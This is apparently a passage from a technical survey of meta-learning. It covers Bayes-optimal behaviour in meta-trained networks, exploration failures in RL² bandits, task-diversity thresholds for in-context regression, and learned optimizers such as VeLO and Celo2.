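*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with optimal learners on 14 tasks where the optimum can be computed exactly or very nearly. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next value in a random sequence, such as coin tosses, draws from three categories or bell-curve measurements. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every lifetime lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and the researchers trained ten per task from different random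 weights. For the bandits, the reference agent used Gittins indices, which are a very good strategy but strictly optimal only for bandits that go on forever.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the reference agents, with differences close to zero on both the prediction tasks and the bandits. For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions over 500 lifetimes. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because two optimal players can choose different arms when the arms are equally good. The networks still followed the optimum closely in examples with 30 steps, ten more than in training.

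To check whether this had happened only by chance at the end of training, the researchers also measured how far the ten networks for each task were from one another and from the optimum at intervals during training. The networks differed noticeably at first, then all moved towards the optimal behaviour and stayed there. Their play became near-optimal in some parts of the lifetime before others.

Similar behaviour could still come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also examined the memory. They used the idea of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A so that the two stay in step on every input and give the same outputs. If each simulates the other, the machines are equivalent. Real networks never match perfectly, so the researchers trained a small separate network to translate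 the states and measured two kinds of error on new lifetimes. The *state dissimilarity* is the distance between the translated state and the other machine's actual state. The *output dissimilarity* is the change in behaviour when the other machine acts from the translated state.

The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well. When the researchers translated a network's memory into the optimal agent's counts and let the optimal agent act from there, it behaved nearly the same as the network, and both kinds of error were low. When they translated the counts into network memory instead, the network's outputs sometimes clearly differed from the optimal agent's.

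Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent identical counts, but may leave the network in two different memory states. If they do, a translation can't be right for both histories, because it maps each pair of counts to a single memory state. As with the coin network, training puts no pressure on the memory to be compact. The method may have added to the mismatch. The researchers translated only the few directions in which the network's memory varied most, which covered 88% to 97% of the variation after training, and set the rest to average values.

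In the bandit tasks, networks with random, untrained weights also showed low state dissimilarity. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*. A large random recurrent network tends to end up in a different state after each possible history, so its memory contains the whole record in scrambled form, and the translating network can learn to recover the counts from it. Low state dissimilarity therefore shows only that the memory retains the information. Showing that a network has learned to use the information also requires comparing outputs, and the untrained networks did not reproduce the optimal agents' computation.

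*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test on more varied problems, including bandits whose payouts change over time and a task in which the agent can give up a small reward to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Ordinary RL² agents often played near-optimally without memory states that matched the compact Bayesian ones. The researchers then added a module that learns to predict the next observation and reward, and gave the policy only that module's short summary of the past. This brought the states closer to the Bayesian ones and improved performance where the agent had to seek information. In a harder version of the eleven-arm task, ordinary RL² struggled and only the version with the predictive module found the optimal strategy, which suggests that reward alone can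 be a weak signal for learning what to remember.

### When training falls short of the optimum

The derivation describes the minimum of the loss. A real network reaches it only if some setting of its weights can produce the Bayesian answers and the outer loop finds that setting. Binz and colleagues worry less about the first condition, because a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees the second, and they cite the Alchemy benchmark, where the outer loop failed. The outer loop also fell short on Duan and colleagues' 50-arm bandit, where imitation produced a better strategy than reinforcement learning did.

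Capacity can still matter. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks with no memory that saw only a window of recent steps, and these did much worse when the window was short. On some tasks, a window as long as the lifetime brought performance nearly back to the LSTM's level, while on others performance stopped improving as the window grew. *Learning Source Structure*, a 2026 paper, gives a way to tell whether a gap from the Bayesian predictor comes from limited capacity or limited training. If the architecture can represent the predictor, the gap should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences. Otherwise it should level off. In one of the paper's tests, a fourfold increase in training changed the gap of a four-layer transformer by less than 0.0002 bits, while an eight-layer one was still improving.

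Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, have put the distance into a formula. They consider a transformer that reads examples of an unknown function, each an input with its output, and then predicts the output for a new input. Under squared error, its average error is exactly the sum of two terms. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal Bayesian predictor, and only more examples at test time can reduce it. The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the ideal ones, and it is the part that training can reduce. For a simplified transformer, they prove that the expected gap is at most of the order of

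$$k^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{k}{nN}+\frac1N,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $k$ is the number of features the network computes, $N$ the number of training prompts, $n$ the number of examples in each, $d$ the dimension of an example and $\alpha$ a measure of how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features allow a closer approximation, but they also take more data to fit.

Their experiments with a GPT-2 architecture agree with the general shape of the bound. The gap shrank as $N$ or $n$ grew, and a formula that combines the two explained 91% of the variation in the results, against 3% for $N$ alone and 2% for $n$ alone. The network often needed only about three examples to identify whether the hidden function came from the linear or the nonlinear family. The proof covers only transformers that weight all examples equally, which ordinary transformers don't do. It also assumes that training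 finds the parameters with the lowest error on the training prompts, so the worry about the outer loop remains.

Nobody can measure the Bayes gap directly in a task whose optimal solution is unknown, such as the Adaptive Agent's 3D world. In such tasks, the theory predicts what training pushes a network towards, but not how close a particular network has come.

### Which prior did the network learn?

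A network can also approximate Bayesian behaviour under a different prior from the one its designers intended. Its next prediction alone reveals little about which prior that is. For example, one predictor might assume that every coin is fair, and another that every coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both give heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, but after one head the second predictor is certain of another.

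Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover a trained transformer's implicit prior by letting it generate its own data. Starting from an empty prompt, the transformer predicts the first toss, the program draws an outcome with the predicted probability and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats many times. The fraction of heads in the finished sequence is one sample of a coin from the implicit prior, and many such sequences give the whole distribution. Sequences that start from a prompt of real tosses give the implicit *posterior*, the network's distribution over coins after that evidence. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed probabilities of heads, the recovered prior was close to the exact one, and so was the posterior after a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses.

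They then trained transformers on a limited pool of tasks drawn from a broad distribution. With only eight linear functions in the pool, the network's implicit prior was concentrated on those eight. With larger pools, its posterior moved towards the one that the broad distribution implies. This was suboptimal, because the training sequences still came only from the pool and a prior restricted to the pool would have scored better. With 32 linear functions, the network first behaved as if any function from the broad distribution were possible, and later in training it specialized to the 32 it had seen. The prior a learner ends up with therefore depends on the size of the pool and on when training stops.

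When the network was given a function from outside a pool of eight, its implicit posterior matched neither the posterior under the pool nor the one under the broad distribution. The researchers can't tell whether the network computes something else in this case or their method fails, because the method relies on assumptions about the generated sequences that they could not verify for a trained transformer.

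A trained learner keeps the prior it learned in training even when conditions change. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tested transformers that receive examples of a task along with a description, which is sometimes irrelevant. When the descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks made nearly optimal use of them. In the worst case, a description was worth 14.3 examples to the network, compared with 16.1 for the ideal predictor. Networks trained with descriptions that were right 90% of the time kept treating them as about 90% reliable even when every test description was right, and got only 60% of the possible benefit.

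### Optimal behaviour doesn't require search

A network can behave Bayes-optimally without searching. The coin predictor adds one to a count after each toss and then does one division. It doesn't compare alternatives, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, although no other predictor can do better on its tasks. Binz and colleagues note that in meta-learned inference generally, all the optimization takes place in the outer loop, and the network needs only one forward pass to learn something new.

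Bandits look more promising for search, but an agent can also play a small one optimally from a lookup table. The formula for $Q$ refers to the best action at every later step, so an agent could evaluate it before each pull by working through the possible futures. With two machines that pay a coin or nothing, though, the only relevant history is the number of wins and losses on each machine. Over a lifetime of 20 pulls, only 8,855 combinations of these four counts can occur before a pull. Someone could work out the best arm for each combination in advance, and an agent that looked up the answers would play exactly like one that plans. Mikulik and colleagues' reference agent worked much like this, using Gittins indices computed beforehand.

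The simulation test can't distinguish the two agents either. Both keep the same four counts and make the same choices, so each simulates the other perfectly. They differ in how they get from the counts to the choice. An LSTM with a few layers does far too little computation at each pull to go through the roughly one trillion possible sequences of actions and results in a full lifetime. It therefore can't plan exhaustively, but it could still do a shallower search over a few options, and the only way to find that search would be to examine the computation between memory and action.

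## When does the same training produce a fixed habit instead of a learner?

An agent that plays from a lookup table is still a learner if the entry it uses depends on its experience so far in that lifetime. RL² training can also produce a network that ignores its experience. This is unsurprising when the left machine pays better in every lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed in *Learning Not to Learn* that it can also happen when the better machine varies between lifetimes, because the agent can lose more reward by finding out which machine is better than it gains from knowing.

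### When learning doesn't pay

The task has two arms. One always pays 0, and the other pays random amounts around a mean $\mu$, which stays fixed for a lifetime of $T$ pulls. For each new lifetime, the program draws $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the *spread across tasks*. When $\sigma_p$ is small, the uncertain arm is almost never worth playing, but when $\sigma_p$ is 2, it is the better arm in about 31% of lifetimes. The *noise per pull*, $\sigma_l$, is the standard deviation of the payouts around $\mu$, and it determines how many pulls the agent needs to estimate $\mu$.

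Suppose the agent pulls the uncertain arm $n$ times, estimates its mean, and then plays the arm that looks better for the rest of the lifetime. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^*=\arg\max_n\Bigl[-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0\mid\mu)\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{-1/\sigma_p^2+n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+n/\sigma_l^2}.$$

The term $-n$ is the expected loss from exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is a weighted average of the prior mean of −1 and the average reward so far, $\bar r$. The agent stays with the uncertain arm only if $\hat\mu$ is positive, and it then earns $\mu$ on each of the remaining $T-n$ pulls.

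The table gives the average total reward that this formula yields when the spread is 2.

| Exploratory pulls | Lifetime 100, noise 9 | Lifetime 100, noise 10 | Lifetime 200, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 10.4 |
| 17 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 11.7 |

At noise 9 and a lifetime of 100, the best plan is to explore eight times. At noise 10 it is never to explore, and no noise level in between makes two or three pulls the best choice. The reason is that a little exploration is worse than none. With noise 9, a single payout would have to exceed 20 to push the estimate above zero, which happens about 1% of the time, so one pull costs 1 and almost never changes what the agent does next. Exploration pays only if there is enough of it to change the decision reasonably often. As the noise rises, the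 peak at eight pulls sinks until it falls below the value of not exploring, and the optimum then jumps to zero. (The formula assumes that the agent fixes $n$ in advance. An agent that could give up early after bad payouts would do at least as well, so for such an agent the boundary may lie at somewhat higher noise.)

Lange and Sprekeler then trained 400 RL² networks over a grid of spreads and noise levels. They counted exploratory pulls by testing the networks on lifetimes in which the uncertain arm's mean was exactly −1, so every pull of that arm was exploration. As the theory predicts, the networks explored in one region of the grid and always chose the safe arm in the other, and the boundary between the regions shifted with the length of the lifetime. Networks in the second region chose the safe arm even in lifetimes where the other arm was better, although they received the rewards as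 inputs. Their hidden states settled into a single pattern, whereas those of the networks that explored settled into one of two, depending on which arm was better.

The habit is the Bayes-optimal policy for such tasks, or close to it, so it is a failure only if the designers wanted a learner and assumed that varied tasks would be enough to produce one.

### A strategy for one lifetime

The last two columns of the table differ only in lifetime length. An agent trained on lifetimes of 100 pulls at noise 10 would learn never to explore, and in a lifetime of 200 it would miss an average gain of nearly 12. Conversely, an agent that had learned to explore 17 times would lose about 4 on average in a lifetime of 100, while always pulling the safe arm would lose nothing.

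The same thing happened in a more complex task, a 6×6 grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, and both moved between lifetimes. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the starting corner and could go again. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked to the small, certain reward over and over. Agents trained on longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one, memorized the route and repeated it. Some agents turned back to the small reward when too few steps remained to reach the better one.

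When Lange and Sprekeler tested these agents on lifetimes they had not trained on, the reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lifetimes grew. They point out that engineers who want a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, have reason to train it on short lifetimes. But short lifetimes favour fixed habits, or exploration too brief to find the best behaviour. Learned optimizers have a related problem with the length of their training runs.

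### When learning pays and training misses it

Near the boundary, the result also depended on the network's random initial weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in these weights, on a task just inside the region where exploring is optimal. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, and the others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

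The table's column for noise 9 suggests why. A policy that never explores earns 0 and one that explores eight times earns 1.1, but exploring one, two or three times earns less than not exploring. The two-pull example with mirror-image arms had no such dip. Here, a network that has drifted towards the safe arm earns less with each small move back towards exploring. Because the outer loop follows small changes in reward, it tends to keep the network on the safe arm.

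In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained RL² on a bandit whose first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay 0 on average, but usually one of them pays much more than the first. In four of five training runs, the resulting network pulled only the first arm, for a total of exactly 50 over 100 pulls. The five runs averaged 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When they lowered the guaranteed payment from 0.5 to 0, RL² did well, even though the new task offered strictly less reward.

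They explain the failure as a trap that begins with the network's random initial weights. Even when the network finds a good arm, it doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring yields less reward than the guaranteed 0.5 and the outer loop trains the network to stop exploring. It then no longer encounters situations where it could learn to exploit a discovery, so exploring never becomes worthwhile. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, had already described this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning to explore well and learning to exploit well each depend on the other.

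The same failure occurred in mazes that Norman and Clune built with three visible goals, each of which has only a 30% chance of being good and otherwise loses the agent a point. All five RL² runs learned to spin on the spot and scored 0, while perfect play would average at most 0.64. HyperX, a method from *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a bonus for visiting novel states during training, but it averaged only 0.07. Norman and Clune's own method trains one policy only to gather information and another only to use it, then combines them after training. It scored 0.47 in the mazes and 127.7 on the bandit, so training on these tasks can produce a learner.

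### Learning only the tasks on a list

A network can also fall between a fixed habit and a general learner, adapting only to tasks from its training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a network needs before it can adapt to new ones.

In their experiments, a task is a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. The transformer reads up to 16 examples, each an input $x$ and an output $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ such tasks from a bell-curve distribution and trained only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They could then compare the network with two ideal predictors. The *specialized* predictor assumes that only the $M$ training tasks exist and, like the ideal coin predictor,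 weights each by the evidence:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)}\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_i$ is the squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The *general* predictor is ridge regression, $\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, a textbook method that fits any $w$ and is optimal if all tasks in the bell-curve distribution are possible. ($X$ and $y$ contain the example inputs and outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.)

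For any finite number of training tasks $M$, the specialized predictor has the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched it and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. To locate the transition, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the amount of data per task. Below about 16,000 tasks ($2^{14}$), more data made the network more specialized. At about 33,000 ($2^{15}$) and above, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the specialized predictor has a lower training loss.

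The threshold depends on the network and the task. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening them raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but worsened performance. Doubling the number of hidden values roughly doubled the threshold, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

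### What later work has found about the threshold

The main dispute is whether the general method lasts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same set-up in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approach ridge regression and then specialize. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same order in transformers trained on 32 linear functions.

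Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In their model, the log-odds that a network behaves like the specialized predictor are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ the specialized predictor's advantage in loss, and $\Delta C$ a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and a third inside $\Delta C$, come from fitting the model to trained networks. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later the advantage in loss accumulates and the network specializes. With more tasks the penalty grows and the advantage shrinks, so the switch comes much later. The model explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' regression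 predictions. It also predicts that networks keep drifting towards specialization at high task diversity, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues concluded. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift of this kind in networks that predict draws from urns.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds, which may account for part of the disagreement. They trained small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized the chains without finding the general method. Above that number, they found the general method first and later lost it to memorization. The time until they lost it grew steeply with the number of chains. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that this time becomes infinite at about 7,000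 chains, where the network can no longer store them all.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns a general circuit compared with a memorizing one. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit and changed nothing else, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Close to 94 chains, 64 networks with different random initial weights split into those that soon learned the general method and those that never did, much like Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 bandit players.

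Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived when each solution should appear, without fitting any constants. Their documents are random draws from one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over $K$ symbols. The general method is the add-one rule from the coin example, extended to $K$ outcomes. The amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on $D$, while specializing takes roughly $DK$ training symbols, about one for each probability to be stored. With enough topics, the general rule therefore appears first, and adding more topics makes it last longer. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. The theory also implies that the network will eventually specialize as the data grow, unless something limits its size or training. If so, the general method that Raventós and colleagues saw above their threshold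 would survive only because of such limits, which is plausible but untested for their networks.

The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of the space of possible tasks the training set covered, and found a similar switch from a specialized to a general solution once coverage was wide enough.

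In these experiments, training across many tasks was not enough to produce a learner. Adapting also had to bring a net benefit within the lifetime, and the outer loop had to find a solution that adapts. The regression results show that the outer loop can also err in the opposite direction and settle, at least for a time, on a more general method than its objective rewards.

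## How can an optimizer be learned, and how well do learned optimizers work?

The designer of a learned optimizer supplies its inner objective, the loss of the network being trained (the optimizee), whereas the regression networks had to infer their task from examples. The outer loop therefore trains only the method for lowering that loss.

### One small rule for every weight

Hand-designed optimizers mostly work on one weight at a time. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (the momentum, $u$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$), and changes the weight by

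$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The momentum averages out noise, and the division removes the gradient's scale. A weight with a steady gradient of 100 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by about $\alpha$ per step.

A learned optimizer keeps ingredients like these and replaces the formula with a small neural network. *Celo2* describes the design on which the leading recent versions build. For each weight, the program computes 39 numbers, including the weight itself, its gradient, its momentum over three different time spans, and running averages of the squared gradient for the weight and for its row and column in the weight matrix. A network with two layers of four units turns them into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the update is

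$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}.$$

The direction can be positive or negative. The exponential is always positive, so it changes the size of the step but not its sign. The designers fix both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at 0.001 to keep outer training stable.

This network has only 197 weights. It has to be small because it runs once for each weight in the model being trained, at every step. The same 197 weights compute every update, so a rule trained on tiny networks can run on a network of any size.

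Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM with two layers of 20 units as their optimizer and gave it only the gradient as input. It kept a separate memory for each weight, so it could form its own running averages. One shared rule wasn't enough for an image classifier that combined two types of layer, so they trained a separate LSTM for each type.

### Training the rule

As a formula, the outer objective, the optimizee's loss averaged over a run and over many tasks, leads to the weights

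$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L(\theta_t)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the optimizer's weights and $T$ is the number of inner steps. A task consists of a dataset, a loss and a set of starting weights. Users usually care more about the loss at the end of the run, but Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted the loss at every step equally, because scoring only the end would make the final step the only source of information for training the optimizer.

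To improve $\phi$, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in it would affect the losses. The obvious method is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the whole run. Part of the result is a product with one factor for every inner step:

$$\frac{dL_T}{d\phi}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial\theta_T}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T}\frac{\partial\theta_i}{\partial\theta_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial\phi}.$$

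Long products of this kind tend to explode or vanish. Suppose the optimizee has one weight with loss $\tfrac12 c\,\theta^2$, and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Each step multiplies the weight by $1-\alpha c$. If $\alpha c$ is 1.95, the weight's magnitude shrinks by 5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about $5\times10^{-23}$ of its starting value. If $\alpha c$ is 2.05, the magnitude grows by 5% per step, to about $10^{21}$ times its starting value. A change of about 5% in the step size therefore determines whether the weight converges or diverges, and the outer gradient is close to zero when it converges and extremely large when it diverges.

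*Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) notes that even exact gradients can have so much variance that they are useless. Truncation, or backpropagating through only a short stretch of the run, keeps the gradients from exploding but also biases them. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes a case where the truncated gradients pointed away from the true one.

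*Evolution strategies* avoid backpropagating through the run. The program makes $n$ copies of the optimizer, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each, trains networks with every copy, and records the outer loss $J$. The estimate of the outer gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\phi+\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Noise that led to a high loss gets a large weight in the sum, and the outer loop moves $\phi$ the opposite way. Because the estimate averages over many slightly different optimizers, it follows a smoothed version of the outer loss, in which a cliff like the one at $\alpha c=2$ becomes a slope. The drawback is the cost. In the basic form, the program has to finish whole training runs before it can change $\phi$ once, although a variant called persistent evolution strategies allows updates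 partway through.

### VeLO

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google used about 4,000 TPU-months to train a single general-purpose optimizer. A TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month. A program generated the training tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a dataset, a loss and a size. The networks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

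In VeLO, an LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of the small network separately for each tensor, meaning a block of weights such as one layer's matrix. The LSTM's inputs are summary statistics, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so the update rule can differ between layers and change during a run. This adds little computation because the network being trained has far fewer tensors than weights. The user doesn't choose a step size but has to enter the planned number of steps.

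Metz and colleagues also changed the outer objective from the average loss over the run to the loss at the end. This gave lower final losses, but a network trained with VeLO may stall or even get worse in the middle of a run. The outer objective can therefore affect how a learned optimizer trains a network, even when the designer supplies the inner loss.

VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 fairly small test tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, one run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a relative of Adam.

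Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested these claims independently on four larger tasks from the benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The tasks were predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images and predicting properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. For each task they set one target on the training data and another on held-out validation data, and measured how long each optimizer took to reach them. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on all four tasks, and a missed target adds nothing to the score.

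| Optimizer | Training targets reached (of 4) | Training score | Validation targets reached (of 4) | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |

VeLO's outer objective was training loss, and on that measure untuned Adam won every task. VeLO did best on validation data, probably because it minimized the training loss less effectively, as Rezk and colleagues suggest. Several of these tasks are prone to overfitting, where fitting the training data more closely makes a network worse on new data. After a fixed number of steps on the image task, VeLO's training loss was 0.105 and Adam's 0.047, but VeLO's validation loss was 1.50 and Adam's 1.94. By contrast, on the molecule task VeLO had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers and the highest validation loss.

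They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depend on the number of training steps the user enters. With the true number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not for advertisements. With 75% of that number, it reached the target for advertisements but not for molecules.

Several differences could explain why the two evaluations disagree. The 83 tasks were more similar to VeLO's training tasks than the other four were, and the original headline comparison counted steps, although a VeLO step takes longer than an Adam step. With only four tasks in the other evaluation, a single target can change a score by up to a quarter. Still, the compute used to train VeLO was justified only if VeLO would speed up new tasks, and it didn't reliably do so on these four.

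### Celo2

Later researchers tried to get better results with far less computing power. *Celo* (2025) reduced outer training to 24 GPU-hours and beat tuned standard optimizers on a range of tasks, but performed somewhat worse than VeLO. Celo learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule, and the *Celo2* paper attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to that schedule.

In Celo2 the user sets the step size, as with Adam, so it gives up VeLO's main convenience. The learned network has two layers of eight units and outputs only a direction. Two fixed operations then process the update to each weight matrix. The first makes the matrix approximately orthonormal, which gives all the independent directions in which it acts about the same strength. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies the *Newton–Schulz* step five times:

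$$X\leftarrow 3.4445\,X-4.775\,XX^\top X+2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X.$$

If an update has a strength of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, both strengths come out at about 0.70. The weights therefore move about as far in rare directions, where the raw update would barely move them, as in common ones. The second operation divides the result by its root-mean-square size, so that only the user's step size determines how far the weights move. Celo2 uses ordinary Adam for some parameters, such as word embeddings.

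The table shows the main differences between the three designs.

| | Andrychowicz and colleagues | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for each weight | LSTM | Small network whose weights another LSTM writes | Small fixed network |
| Input from the inner run | Gradient | Gradient statistics, loss, progress | Gradient statistics |
| Step size | Learned | Learned | Set by the user |
| Outer objective | Sum of losses | Final loss | Average loss |
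| Outer gradient | Truncated backpropagation | Evolution strategies on full runs | Persistent evolution strategies |

A 30-million-parameter language model trained with a simpler version of Celo2 that lacks the Newton–Schulz step reached a validation loss of 3.81. Variants of this version had higher losses, at 3.90 with the learned magnitude restored, 3.96 without output normalization, and 4.42 without *task augmentation*. Task augmentation multiplies the optimizee's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 during outer training, which exposes the learned rule to gradients of very different sizes.

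### Against Adam and Muon

Comparing Celo2 with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, is a good test of how much Celo2's learned part contributes. Muon applies the Newton–Schulz step to plain momentum, and one variant of Celo2 differs only in applying that step to the learned update instead. When both were used to train a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned update had almost no advantage over momentum. The final validation losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2 also took about 1.3 times as long per step as Adam and needed more memory.

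Later in 2026, Huang, Thérien and colleagues reported similar results in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reached 75.8% accuracy with a convolutional network and 74.0% with a vision transformer. Celo2 reached 75.8% and 75.9%, while an older learned optimizer without Celo2's fixed operations reached only 65.3% and 32.1%. On language models, a version of Celo2 that they had retrained with their own method beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. They conclude that their learned optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones do, and attribute this partly to the small scale of the outer training.

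By late 2026, learned optimizers could match or beat well-tuned AdamW on these tasks, but had no consistent advantage over Muon. The best of them learn much less of the optimization method than VeLO does.

### New kinds of network

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their 2016 optimizer on a network with one layer of 20 units. It also worked well on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers. It failed when they changed the gradients' behavior by replacing each unit's sigmoid activation function, which levels off for large inputs, with a ReLU, which keeps rising.

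VeLO, with its much broader training, worked on several kinds of network that were absent from that training. It beat Adam-type optimizers with tuned step sizes on models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs and on MLP-Mixers, a type of image classifier. On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, it did better in 46,000 steps than the baseline did in 184,000. But it fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. Even at 100 million parameters, language models often diverged until Metz and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights.

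VeLO did worst in reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With one training algorithm, the robot walked but earned much less reward than with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still. Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such tasks are hard for learned optimizers. The agent's own behaviour determines its data, so the gradients are noisy and their distribution keeps changing. During outer training, a poor optimizer also produces a poor agent, which then collects poor data for improving the optimizer. They trained many agents at staggered stages so that every outer update included gradients from the beginning, middle and end of training. They also built the form of Adam's formula into the optimizer, with networks supplying the numerator and denominator. After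 training only on toy tasks, their optimizer worked on simulated robots.

Celo2's outer training used only four sets of images, shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and no reinforcement learning. It still performed about as well as tuned AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stagnated at much lower scores. A learned optimizer can therefore work in a new domain without training on similar tasks. Celo2's advantage over VeLO may come from its fixed normalization and from the step size the researchers chose for each game, neither of which the outer loop had to learn.

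### What the optimizers had learned

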